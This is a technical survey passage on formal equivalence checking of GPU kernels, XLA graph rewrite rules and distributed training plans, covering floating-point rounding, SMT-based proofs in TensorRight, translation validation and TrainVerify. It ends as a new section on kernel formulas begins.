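# Formal equivalence checking of tensor programs, GPU kernels and floating-point code

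## GPU kernels, rounding, and four meanings of "the same result"

Formal equivalence checking uses mathematical proof to show that two programs compute the same function. In work on neural networks, it usually compares a fast implementation with a slower, trusted one called the reference. A neural network runs as a long series of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers in one or more dimensions), and programmers, compilers and, more recently, language models keep rewriting the code for these operations to make it faster. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) list projects at NVIDIA, Stanford and several companies in which language models write GPU code, and note that none of these projects currently gives a formal guarantee that the new code is correct.

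Anyone who attempts such a proof must first decide what "the same" means, because GPUs round almost every arithmetic result and a faster program usually rounds in different places.

### From a model to machine code

A researcher typically writes a model in PyTorch, a Python library, as a series of calls to operators such as matrix multiplication, attention or normalization. Software can record these calls as a computation graph, whose nodes are operators and whose edges are the tensors passed between them. A compiler can then rewrite the graph, for example by fusing two neighbouring operators into one. XLA, the compiler beneath the JAX framework, needs all tensor sizes and the whole data-flow graph in advance for its more aggressive rewrites. Without a compiler, PyTorch calls a ready-made routine for each operator. Either way, the computation runs in kernels, functions that thousands of GPU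 threads execute at once, each on its own part of the data.

Programmers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's C++-based language and runtime, or in Triton, a Python-based language. Both compile to PTX, NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set, which no chip executes directly. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that the CUDA compiler splits a source file into CPU code and GPU code and translates the GPU code into PTX. The program ptxas then turns the PTX into binary code for one generation of chips, or the GPU driver does so when the application starts. Different generations have different instruction sets, so this last step lets an application from 2018 run on a GPU from 2025.

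PTX is a convenient level for equivalence checking because it is the lowest one that NVIDIA documents, and a tool that reads it can compare a CUDA kernel with a Triton kernel. But ptxas behaves more like a compiler than a plain assembler, so the code that such a tool checks goes through another translation before the chip runs it. PTX also grows with the hardware (NVIDIA's *PTX ISA* had reached version 9.3 by May 2026), and a checker must model each new instruction before it can handle kernels that use it.

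NVIDIA's introductory kernel, which adds two vectors element by element, compiles to 22 PTX instructions. One of them adds two floating-point numbers. Nearly all the others fetch parameters, work out which element the thread should handle, or compute memory addresses, so even in a kernel this simple there are more ways to get an address wrong than to get the arithmetic wrong.

In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) observe that a few dozen operators account for nearly all the computation of a large language model, yet programmers keep rewriting them. Their main example is attention, which engineers rewrote for the asynchronous copies of NVIDIA's Ampere chips, then for Hopper's new hardware for moving tensors and multiplying matrices. Engineers also specialized it by attention head size and by whether the server is reading a prompt or generating tokens, tuned it for each number format, and ported it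 to Triton. Two popular serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, each ship their own version of one normalization step, with vLLM's written for any layer width and SGLang's for expected widths. A correct but slow version of each operator already exists, so the only reason to write another is speed, which comes from specializing the code with tiles sized for a particular shape, manually managed shared memory, and lower-precision sums.

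### What happens when a kernel runs

When a program on the CPU launches a kernel, it creates many threads, often millions according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, that all run the same function. Each thread has a unique pair of indices, its number within its thread block and the block's number within the grid of all blocks. The launch configuration fixes the tensor shapes, the number of blocks and the number of threads per block.

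In the vector addition, thread $t$ of block $b$ handles element $i = t + b \cdot T$, where $T$ is the number of threads per block, and does nothing if $i$ is at least the length of the vector. For 1,000 elements and blocks of 128 threads, the CPU launches 8 blocks, or 1,024 threads, and the last 24 threads have no work. If the programmer forgets to compare $i$ with the length, those 24 threads write past the end of the output.

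A thread block (some papers call it a CTA, for cooperative thread array) is a group of threads that share fast memory and can wait for one another. Driscoll and colleagues report that a block has 128 to 1,024 threads and 48 to 256 kilobytes of shared memory, depending on the chip. Threads in a block run in groups of 32 called warps, and threads in the same warp can exchange values directly. Each thread also has its own registers. Every thread in the launch can access global memory, which holds gigabytes and keeps its contents between launches. The contents of shared memory are lost when its block finishes, so a kernel must write its results to global memory. In a typical kernel, threads load one tile of a tensor from global into shared memory, compute on it there, and write the result back.

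Threads that cooperate have to wait for one another at barriers. In an example from NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, 128 threads each copy one number into shared memory. Each thread then waits at a barrier, `__syncthreads()` in CUDA, until the whole block has arrived, and afterwards thread 0 adds up the 128 numbers. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read a cell before another thread has filled it. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes.

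The outcome of a data race depends on timing, so a run that gives the right sum is poor evidence that the kernel is correct. Driscoll and colleagues mention a widely cited GPU tutorial whose code relies on an implicit synchronization within warps that disappeared after CUDA 9.0. The code could pass its tests on the old system and still be wrong.

The rules are stricter between blocks because the GPU may run them in any order, at the same time or one after another. With few exceptions (newer chips allow small clusters of cooperating blocks), no block may depend on the result of another. A computation that must pass results between blocks across the grid therefore takes several launches. For example, in the split-K method of matrix multiplication, each block of the first launch writes a partial sum to global memory, and a second launch adds the partial sums.

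### Rounding

A floating-point number has the form $\pm 1.f \times 2^e$, where the fraction $f$ has a fixed number of binary digits and the exponent $e$ is an integer from a limited range. Most real numbers fall between two numbers of this form. For example, 2/3 in binary is 0.101010… without end, so the hardware stores the nearest number it can represent. When two are equally near, it stores the one whose last digit is 0.

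Let $p$ be the number of fraction digits. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring floating-point numbers lie $2^{e-p}$ apart, so the nearest one is at most half that distance away. Relative to a number of size at least $2^e$, the error is then at most $2^{-(p+1)}$. This quantity is the unit roundoff, written $u$, the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. For an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, written here as $\circ$, the computed result satisfies

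$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

as long as the result neither overflows the exponent range nor falls so close to zero that digits drop off. Neural networks mostly use three formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Unit roundoff $u$ | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
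| float16 | 5 | 10 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | $2^{-8} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

Short floating-point formats are too coarse to count very far. If a program starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 1, the total stops growing at 256 in bfloat16, because 257 lies halfway between the neighbouring values 256 and 258 and rounds back down. The total stops growing at 2,048 in float16 and at 16,777,216 in float32.

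Rounding makes floating-point addition non-associative, so moving the parentheses can change the result. In float32, the numbers around $10^8$ lie 8 apart, so $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$, and $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0. Reordered as $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$, the same calculation gives 1. Every operation here obeys the rule above. In the first order, the addition loses 1 part in $10^8$, well within $u$, and the subtraction is exact. But the subtraction cancels the $10^8$, and the exact answer is the 1 that was lost to rounding.

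Differences are usually far smaller. In a white paper on floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA adds the next float32 values above 2, 1 and 8 and gets two results that differ in the last digit, depending on which pair it adds first. Such differences are common on GPUs because parallel programs rearrange sums. A plain loop computes the dot product of two vectors of length 4 as $((a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) + a_3b_3) + a_4b_4$, while a parallel version adds in a tree, $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) + (a_3b_3 + a_4b_4)$. Kernels commonly sum within each block and then combine the blocks, so changing the number of threads per block regroups the sum and can change the result of the same source code.

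Some kernels do not even reproduce their own results. If threads add their partial sums to one memory cell with atomic instructions, each update is indivisible but the updates happen in no fixed order, so the rounded total can change from run to run. One of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries now has a setting that lets the programmer choose between no guarantee, identical bits on every run on the same GPU, and identical bits across different GPUs. The guarantee across GPUs makes large sums take 20 to 30 percent longer.

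Small differences also have two causes unrelated to order. The first is the fused multiply-add, a GPU operation that computes $xy + z$ and rounds once instead of twice. NVIDIA gives a pair of float32 inputs for which the fused version returns the exact answer, $2^{-46}$, while a separate multiplication and addition return 0. The IEEE 754 standard, which governs floating-point arithmetic on CPUs and GPUs, allows both. The second cause is the way libraries compute functions such as sine and exponential. Correct rounding takes so much computation for these functions that most libraries only keep the error within a documented limit. CPU and GPU libraries implement the functions independently, so their results often differ slightly on the same input.

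### Four standards of agreement

Let $P$ and $R$ be an optimized program and its reference as they run in floating point, and let $p$ and $r$ be the functions they would compute if every operation were exact. People who call two programs "equivalent" may mean any of four things.

- Bit-exact equivalence: $P(x)$ and $R(x)$ have the same bits for every floating-point input $x$.
- Equivalence over the reals: $p(x) = r(x)$ for every real input $x$. Rounding plays no part in the claim.
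- Agreement within a proved error bound: a proof shows that $|P(x) - r(x)| \le B$ for every $x$ in a stated range, where $B$ limits the distance between the computed result and the exact one.
- Agreement within a tolerance on sampled inputs: $P(x)$ and $R(x)$ were close for the particular inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that somebody tried.

Bit-exact equivalence does not imply equivalence over the reals, even though it sounds stronger. A float32 program that returns $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ matches, bit for bit, a program that returns 0, though in exact arithmetic the first returns 1. Equivalence over the reals does not imply bit-exact equivalence either. The expressions $(a + b) - c$ and $(a - c) + b$ are equal for all real numbers, but at $a = c = 10^8$ and $b = 1$ their float32 values are 0 and 1. A proof over the reals therefore does not limit the rounding error, and a guarantee about the GPU's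 actual output also requires an error bound. If the exact results $p$ and $r$ are equal, and the computed results $P$ and $R$ are within $B_P$ of $p$ and $B_R$ of $r$ respectively, then $P$ and $R$ differ by at most $B_P + B_R$.

Developers normally design optimized kernels to be equivalent to their references over the reals, and they confirm this only by checking that outputs agree on sampled inputs. Driscoll and colleagues write that optimized kernels are "almost never" bit-wise equivalent to their references, because most optimizations reorder arithmetic when they distribute work among threads. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations.

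Bit-exactness is sometimes the wrong requirement, because a kernel that matches a reference implementation bit for bit also reproduces its numerical failures. The textbook formula for softmax, a step of attention, turns numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into the fractions $e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, keeps track of the largest input so far, $M$, and in effect computes $e^{x_i - M} / \sum_j e^{x_j - M}$. The two formulas agree over the reals because the factor $e^{-M}$ cancels. In float32, the textbook formula overflows once an input passes about 88.7, so an input of 100 yields infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN (not a number), while the FlashAttention formula still works.

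### The differential test

Developers check a new kernel almost entirely by differential testing. They run it and a trusted reference, usually PyTorch's own implementation, on the same randomly drawn tensors and accept the kernel if the outputs differ by less than a tolerance. The comparison function in PyTorch's *torch.testing* accepts a value when $|\text{actual} - \text{expected}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |\text{expected}|$. The default absolute tolerance, atol, is $10^{-5}$ for all three formats above. The default relative tolerance, rtol, is $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ for float32, $10^{-3}$ for float16 and $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$ for bfloat16, or about 22, 2 and 4 times the unit roundoff, so a bfloat16 kernel may be off by 1.6 percent and pass. Differential testing takes little compute and suits kernels well, since nearly every operator has a precise meaning and an existing implementation.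 Its basic limit is that it checks only a sample of inputs. A float32 tensor of shape 4 × 64 holds 8,192 bits and so has $2^{8192}$ possible values, of which a test tries perhaps a few hundred. The sample is also uneven. PyTorch's helper for random test tensors draws floating-point values between −9 and 9 by default, and a test with those inputs would never reach the softmax overflow at 88.7. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs that differential testing had missed in 23 deployed libraries.

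### What a checker can promise

An equivalence checker's verdict covers all inputs, and its value depends on when that verdict can be wrong. A checker is sound if it never labels two different programs equivalent, and complete if it never rejects two equivalent programs. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "equivalent" is complete.

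Both properties hold only within the checker's model of what programs do. A checker that models floating-point operations as exact real arithmetic can be sound and still declare $(a + b) - c$ equivalent to $(a - c) + b$. That verdict is correct for real numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that the float32 outputs match.

No checker can be sound and complete for all programs and also always finish, because equivalence of arbitrary programs is undecidable. Driscoll and colleagues restrict their checker, Volta, to kernels whose thread counts, tensor sizes, branches and memory addresses are fixed before the run, and they prove it sound and complete for a well-defined class of such kernels. Volta raises an exception on any kernel outside its assumptions. RACER, the checker by Vu and Tan, accepts a wider range of kernels and has a third verdict, Unknown, for pairs it can neither prove equal nor tell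 apart.

When RACER declares two kernels inequivalent, it also returns a witness, a concrete input on which their outputs differ. A witness is easier to trust than a proof because a developer can run both kernels on it and compare the results, provided the difference is large enough to distinguish from rounding error.

Some witnesses come from an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 or cvc5 that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers true. To compare programs $p$ and $r$, a checker uses the solver to look for an $x$ with $p(x) \ne r(x)$. Suppose one program keeps every input with $x \ge 1/2$, the other keeps every input with $x > 1/2$, and both replace the rest by 0. They differ only at $x = 1/2$. Random draws will almost never land on that point, but the solver finds it algebraically. If the solver shows that $p(x) \ne r(x)$ has no solution, the programs are equivalent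 within the model. The solver can also run out of time, which happens fairly often once formulas contain exponentials or long sums, and a sound checker must then return Unknown.

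## Proving graph rewrites and distributed training plans correct

SMT solvers can also compare computation graphs, which are one level above kernels. A graph is simpler than a kernel because it has no threads, barriers or memory addresses, only operators that take and return whole tensors. But a proof about a graph usually has to cover tensors of every shape, whereas a kernel checker such as Volta can fix the shapes in advance.

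A graph rewrite replaces one part of a computation graph with another that produces the same result with less computation. For example, a general tensor product with no axis to sum over is an elementwise multiplication of two suitably repeated tensors, so a compiler can replace the general operator with a faster one. Researchers build models from general-purpose operators, and a long sequence of these often does redundant work that no single operator could avoid. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, count 175 rewrite rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, a pass that XLA runs routinely. Some rules save work directly, and others rearrange the graph so that a later pass can fuse more operators.

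*Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes XLA graphs with thousands of operators, which the compiler optimizes and then divides into hundreds of kernels, typically of 10 to 50 operators each. A wrong rewrite rule therefore corrupts the input to kernel generation in every model that contains the rule's pattern.

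### Merging two slices

A slice $[s:e]$ of a vector keeps the elements from position $s$ up to but not including position $e$, counting from 0. Let $x$ have the 10 elements $x_0, \dots, x_9$. The slice $[2:8]$ returns $x_2, \dots, x_7$, and the slice $[1:4]$ of that result returns $x_3, x_4, x_5$. The single slice $[3:6]$ of $x$ returns the same three elements without the intermediate copy. Jain and colleagues give the general rule:

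$$\mathrm{slice}_{[s_1:e_1]}(\mathrm{slice}_{[s_2:e_2]}(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{slice}_{[s_1+s_2\,:\,e_1+s_2]}(x)$$

The rule requires both original slices to stay inside their inputs. If $x$ has $n$ elements, this means $0 \le s_2 < e_2 \le n$ for the inner slice and $0 \le s_1 < e_1 \le e_2 - s_2$ for the outer one. Suppose a program takes $[2:8]$ and then $[4:8]$. The inner result has only six elements, so the outer slice runs past its end. But the rule produces $[6:10]$, which is a legal slice of $x$ if $n \ge 10$. The compiler would then replace an illegal program with a legal one that returns $x_8$ and $x_9$, which the inner slice had removed.

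XLA's definition of a slice already forbids the illegal program, so the rule doesn't need to state this condition. Other conditions must appear in the rule. For example, XLA slices have a stride, the step between the elements they keep. With a stride of 2, the inner slice $[2:8]$ returns $x_2, x_4, x_6$, and the outer slice $[1:3]$ then returns $x_4, x_6$. The formula above would give $[3:5]$, which is $x_3, x_4$, so the rule as written needs the precondition that the inner stride is 1. Of the 175 XLA rules, 61 have preconditions.

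When the conditions hold, the proof takes one line. Element $i$ of the original result is $x[s_2 + (s_1 + i)]$, element $i$ of the rewritten result is $x[(s_1 + s_2) + i]$, and both results have $e_1 - s_1$ elements. Few rules are this easy to prove. One XLA rule takes the zeros that a program pads around a tensor and moves them into the convolution that follows, since a convolution can do its own padding. The rule does not apply if there are also zeros between the elements, a case where a comment in XLA's source code reads "we cowardly refuse to think about it". The developers have no proofs of the rules, so they rely on unit tests and keep the rules narrow.

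### How TensorRight proves a rule for every shape

Checking a rewrite rule only on tensors of one rank, or number of axes, can miss errors at other ranks. Arora and colleagues construct a rule that, along each axis of a tensor, keeps the first half on its left side and every second element on its right side. Both sides then set to zero every position whose indices are all at least 1. On a vector, only element 0 survives, so the rule is correct. On a 4 × 4 matrix $Y$, position $[0,1]$ also survives because its first index is 0. It holds $Y[0,1]$ on the left and $Y[0,2]$ on the right, so the rule is wrong for matrices and for every higher rank. Since XLA's rules should work for any rank and size, TensorRight must rule out such errors for infinitely many shapes.

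The developer first writes the rule in TensorRight's language, whose operators closely follow XLA's. The developer groups axes that play the same role into an aggregated axis, which can stand for any number of them. In the slice rule, all axes play the same role, so one aggregated axis covers vectors, matrices and higher-rank tensors. The start $s_1$ stands for one integer per axis. A matrix product needs several aggregated axes, because it sums over some axes and keeps others. When two aggregated axes must contain the same number of axes, as in $A + A^{\mathsf{T}}$, the developer puts them in the same rank class.

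TensorRight then works out how many axes it has to check. Suppose a rule fails for tensors with $k+1$ axes, so that left and right differ at some position. TensorRight's theory establishes when one can delete an axis and still have a counterexample:

- The value at a position may depend on conditions, such as whether the position lies beyond the padding. Each condition has to hold on every axis at once. If it is true, it stays true whichever axis one deletes. If it fails on two or more axes, it stays false. Only when it fails on exactly one axis must that axis remain. Each condition therefore protects at most one axis.
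- The two sides may read different elements of the same input tensor. Those elements must stay at different positions, and for this it is enough to keep one axis on which the positions differ. Each pair of reads therefore protects at most one axis.

With $m$ conditions and $n_t$ distinct reads of each input tensor $t$, the number of protected axes is at most

$$k = \max\Big(1,\; m + \sum_t \tbinom{n_t}{2}\Big).$$

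Any counterexample with $k+1$ axes then has at least one axis that can be removed, and the smaller tensors still form a counterexample. So if the rule has no counterexample with $k$ axes, it has none with $k+1$, and by induction none with any larger number. For the false rule above, the two reads and the one condition give $k = 2$, and checking ranks 1 and 2 exposes the error. For the slice rule, $k = 1$.

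The bound is safe but not always tight. Merging two paddings of $l_2$ and $l_1 \ge 0$ zeros into one involves the conditions $a \ge l_2$ and $a \ge l_1 + l_2$ on the position $a$, so the formula gives 2. The second condition implies the first, so checking rank 1 would be enough. The extra checking adds little work in practice. If a rule has several rank classes, TensorRight must check every combination of ranks up to the bounds, but 110 of the rules it proved required only one case.

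At this point each case has a definite rank, while the sizes remain arbitrary. TensorRight uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables instead of numbers, to obtain formulas for one arbitrary output position on each side. It represents an input tensor as an uninterpreted function, a function about which the SMT solver assumes only that equal indices give equal values. Sizes, starts and strides are integer variables with no upper limit. The solver then has to show that, whenever the precondition holds and the left side is a legal program, three things follow:

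1. Both outputs have the same size along each axis.
2. Every legal position in the left output is legal in the right one.
3. The right side is a legal program too, and the two values at that position are equal.

If the solver finds values that break one of these, the developer gets a concrete counterexample.

No finite formula can list all the terms of a sum over an axis of unknown length, so TensorRight leaves the sum unevaluated and tries to show that both sides of the rule add up the same collection of values. The developer supplies a hint that pairs each term on the left with one on the right, and the solver checks that the pairing is one-to-one and that paired terms are equal. This succeeded for 13 of the 17 proved rules that involve sums or other reductions. In the other four, the solver could not handle the pairing or no one-to-one pairing existed, for instance because one side also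 adds zeros. These four are included in the total of 115 proved rules, but a person has to finish the argument for them.

### What TensorRight proved about XLA

Arora and colleagues could express 121 of the 175 XLA rules in TensorRight and proved 115 of them. Jain and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TensorRight, repeat the figure of 115 and give XLA's total as "175+".

| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Expressed | Proved |
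|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise, basic arithmetic | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Elementwise, functions such as exp and power | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums, matrix products, convolutions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Layout-sensitive, such as reshape | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Other rules that change shapes or move data | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

The largest group of rules that TensorRight cannot express involves reshape or bitcast. A reshape reads a tensor's elements as a single sequence and divides that sequence into a new shape, so the axes no longer have separate roles by which TensorRight could group them. Solvers have poor support for logarithms and powers, which excludes most of the advanced elementwise rules, and TensorRight does not yet implement some operators, such as scatter and gather. Of the six rules that it could express but not prove, three involved operations such as division and remainder and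 exceeded the limit of 10 seconds per query. The other three needed facts about sums that TensorRight lacks. None of these failures is evidence that an XLA rule is wrong.

For the rules TensorRight can prove, the proofs are fast enough to run while a developer edits a rule. On a desktop processor, 108 of the 115 took less than a second, and the slowest took 23 seconds. Arora and colleagues also used TensorRight to extend the padding rule that the XLA comment avoids. A convolution can dilate its input by $d$, which places neighbouring elements $d$ positions apart. If a program has already inserted $p$ zeros between the elements and $q$ zeros in front of them, the merged convolution must use a dilation of $d + dp$ and add $dq$ to its front padding. The solver verified this version without a precondition on the zeros between elements, so XLA could apply the rule more often.

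### Axioms and handwritten proofs

TASO, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, searches for new rewrites automatically and proves them from axioms, which are basic equalities between tensor operators. The derivations hold for every shape, but TASO's verifier checks the axioms only on small tensors of fixed size. Its general conclusions therefore rest on the kind of check that the half-slicing example above would pass at rank 1. Each new operator also needs axioms about how it combines with the old ones. When Arora and colleagues tried TASO on XLA's 175 rules, it could express 14 and proved 6 of those, while the other 8 needed additional axioms.

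PET, a system from 2021, tests candidate rewrites at selected positions instead. It divides the output into boxes in which every element is the same linear expression of the inputs, so it can infer the result for the whole box from a few positions. (Mirage, a later system, also relies on random tests.) PET expressed 18 of the XLA rules and proved 16, for tensors of fixed rank and size. Neither system can express a precondition, which excludes 61 of the rules. The comparison somewhat favours TensorRight, because Arora and colleagues designed its language around XLA's operators and the older systems had other aims.

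In 2022, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues used Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, to prove rewrites correct for tensors of arbitrary shape. Their language, ATL, can handle reshapes, which TensorRight cannot. However, a person must write each proof, which a small program in Coq then checks step by step, while TensorRight needs only the rule and, for sums, a hint.

### Checking one compilation at a time

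Even a complete set of proved rules would not guarantee that XLA is correct, because TensorRight proves rules written in its own language, while XLA runs C++ code that is supposed to implement them. If the C++ code omits a precondition, the compiled model can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998, avoids this problem by checking the compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler. After each compilation, a separate tool compares the input program with the output program. The result is narrower than a proof about a rule because it covers only one program, but it covers everything the compiler did to that program, including the effects of bugs in the compiler.

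Tools for the LLVM compiler framework, which XLA uses to produce machine code, take both approaches. Alive, from 2015, proves individual LLVM rewrite rules correct, much as TensorRight does for XLA's. Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues published in 2021, instead compares a function before and after LLVM optimizes it. It translates both versions into formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the optimized version does something the original does not allow. To keep the formulas finite, Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a limit, so it can miss a bug that appears in a later iteration. The developers ran it on LLVM's test suite and reported 47 new bugs.

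Bang, Nam and colleagues applied the method to machine learning compilers in 2022. They validated programs in MLIR, a framework for building compilers that represents programs at several levels, from whole-tensor operators down to loops. With suitable splitting, their tool could check high-level transformations of small image and text classification models such as MobileNet. Exact floating-point formulas for entire tensors would have been too hard for the solver, so the tool starts with a loose description of floating-point arithmetic that allows more behaviours than the hardware has, and adds detail only if validation fails.

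More recent checkers compare whole model graphs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names three, Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, which all use e-graphs. An e-graph stores many versions of an expression by grouping interchangeable subexpressions into classes. A checker can load two computation graphs into one e-graph and apply rewrite rules repeatedly. If the graphs' outputs end up in the same class, a chain of rules connects them. Otherwise, the graphs may differ or a rule may be missing. The paper addresses missing rules by discovering new ones during verification, and it compares implementations of the same model in different frameworks.

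An e-graph checker is sound only if its rewrite rules are, so it depends on proofs like those TensorRight provides. Jain and colleagues, whose system generates compilers for AI accelerators, take XLA's rewrite rules as axioms and define two programs as equivalent if those rules connect them. About a third of the rules have no TensorRight proof.

### Comparing a training plan with a single-device model

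*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-compilation-at-a-time approach to distributed training. Training a large language model takes thousands of GPUs, and a framework divides the work among them. GPUs can process different training examples (data parallelism), split the tensors of one operator (tensor parallelism) or hold different layers (pipeline parallelism). The framework produces an execution plan, a graph of one complete training step that assigns each operator to a GPU and inserts the communication between GPUs.

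Lu and colleagues found 79 bugs specific to distributed training in the commit logs and issue trackers of three frameworks. Such bugs often don't cause a crash. In one case, developers and users discussed a problem for months before they found that the loss was scaled incorrectly. Differential testing is weak here because ordinary rounding differences can hide a real error, and because nobody can run a frontier model on a single GPU to get a reference output.

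TrainVerify checks a distributed training plan against a logical model, which describes the same training step as if one device of unlimited size performed it. For a logical function $f$ and its parallel version $g$, the goal is $g(x) = f(x)$ for all inputs $x$. TrainVerify uses a stricter definition that covers intermediate tensors as well as the final result. Each logical tensor must equal the result of copying, concatenating or adding its parts, depending on how the plan divided it.

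Lu and colleagues take a layer that multiplies an incoming gradient by a fixed weight matrix, $g_x = g_y w$, and run it on four GPUs. GPUs 2 and 3 share the lower half of the batch and compute partial results $r_2$ and $r_3$. An AllReduce operation then adds the partial results and gives both GPUs the total. The plan is correct only if $r_2 + r_3$ equals the lower half of $g_x$ and both GPUs hold that value afterwards. If a configuration function wrongly marks the AllReduce as unnecessary, GPU 3 proceeds with $r_3$ alone. That tensor has the right shape, so training continues with a wrong gradient.

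#### How the comparison works

TrainVerify reads both graphs from nnScaler, a training framework that Lu and colleagues extended. Ordinary traces of PyTorch models contain only the forward pass, so TrainVerify adds the backward pass, the optimizer step and metrics such as the gradient norm. It also records lineage, Lu and colleagues' term for which part of a logical tensor each GPU holds and whether the parts have to be added together. Symbolic execution then turns both graphs into formulas, and the solver Z3 compares them.

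The formula for an entire language model would be far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts the graphs into stages at tensors with lineage. For each stage, the solver has to prove that if the inputs correspond, the outputs do too. Many stages can be checked at once, because each check assumes that the earlier stages will pass. TrainVerify accepts the plan only if every stage passes, which implies that the full models are equivalent.

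A single stage may still contain millions of numbers, and here TrainVerify shrinks the tensors. In a matrix product, every output element comes from the same formula applied to different inputs:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_k a_{i,k}\, b_{k,j}.$$

Lu and colleagues call this shared formula the kernel function (different from a GPU kernel). A second function, the dependency mapping, determines which input elements are used to compute each output element. For most operators in a language model, the mapping is affine, meaning that each input index is a constant plus fixed multiples of the output indices. An affine function is determined by its values at position 0 and one step along each axis, so it is enough to compare the two graphs at the output positions whose indices are all 0 or 1.

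The proof first shows that if the outputs agree at position 0 for all inputs, both graphs use the same kernel function, up to the order of its arguments. It then shows that if the outputs also agree at every position whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, both graphs read their inputs from the same places, again up to order. The graphs therefore agree at every position for tensors of any size.

The shapes of the small tensors must satisfy several constraints for this to work. In a matrix product, the summed axis must have length at least 2, because with only one term, a plan that omits the addition could pass. A reshape that splits an axis of size $N$ into $P \times Q$ must still satisfy $PQ = N$, and the pieces on different GPUs must still fit together. TrainVerify collects these constraints for each stage and uses an optimizer to find the smallest shapes that satisfy them. Operators that do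 not fit the affine pattern, such as looking up word embeddings or selecting the largest $k$ values, need separate handling.

#### Which models it handled

Lu and colleagues checked plans for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on a machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | Layers | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 512 | 2.4 hours |
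| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 27 | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 60 | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 61 | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

The plan for the largest DeepSeek model only approximates the one DeepSeek used, because nnScaler cannot combine the forms of parallelism in the same way. Nine hours on one machine is little compute next to weeks of training on thousands of GPUs. Because the shapes are smaller, verification time hardly depends on batch size, layer width or sequence length. It grows with the number of layers and with the number of pieces the plan cuts each tensor into, since the shrunken tensors still need at least one element per piece.

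Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on 14 known bugs, which they reproduced in plans for Llama 3 8B. TrainVerify rejected all 14 plans, each within a minute. Four failed before the solver ran, because the operators were out of order or the shapes did not match, and the solver stages caught the other ten. This is good evidence that TrainVerify catches these kinds of error, but Lu and colleagues chose the bugs to cover the categories within its scope, so the result does not give a detection rate for all parallelization bugs.

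TrainVerify also found new problems in nnScaler. In one, certain plans split a text sequence into pieces without splitting the table of position information to match, so the model would have treated each piece as the start of a text. The nnScaler developers confirmed the reports.

### Real numbers above, trusted kernels below

TensorRight models tensor elements as integers, booleans or real numbers, and TrainVerify models them as real numbers, so neither models rounding. This does not matter for rules that only move elements, such as the slice merge, because the rewritten program returns the same bits. It does matter for rules that change the arithmetic. For example, dividing by $c$ equals multiplying by $1/c$ over the reals, but in float32, $41/41$ is exactly 1, while computing $1/41$ first and multiplying the rounded result by 41 gives $1 - 2^{-24}$.

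Alive2 takes the opposite approach and models floating-point operations bit by bit, which is feasible for short functions on single numbers and small vectors. The MLIR checker's loose description lies between the two. It allows every result that the hardware could produce, so a successful proof still applies to the rounded computation. However, the checker may fail to prove that a harmless change is correct.

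Lu and colleagues present exact arithmetic as an advantage, because a missing AllReduce can look like rounding noise in a test but is visible in an exact formula. Because it uses exact arithmetic, TrainVerify does not check for rounding drift. Users can also tell TrainVerify to replace a deliberate approximation with its exact version before the comparison. Some plans for DeepSeek-V3, for example, restrict data routing between the model's expert subnetworks to nearby machines to reduce communication. If users replace this restricted routing with the exact version, TrainVerify does not check the effect of the restriction.

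Both systems also assume that every operator in the graph matches its mathematical definition. TensorRight defines a matrix product as a sum of products, whatever code eventually computes it. In TrainVerify, Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operators by hand in symbolic form, and they explicitly exclude kernels, communication libraries and the handling of memory buffers. nnScaler generates the logical model, as a plan for one GPU, as well as the distributed plan, so an error in how it reads the original PyTorch code could appear in both graphs and go unnoticed. A plan that passes every stage can still call one of the faulty attention or normalization kernels that Vu and Tan found in deployed libraries.

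## Turning a parallel GPU kernel into formulas

Checking that a kernel matches its operator's definition requires a formula for the kernel's output. The source code describes only what a single thread does, but the output depends on thousands of threads working together in an order that the hardware determines.

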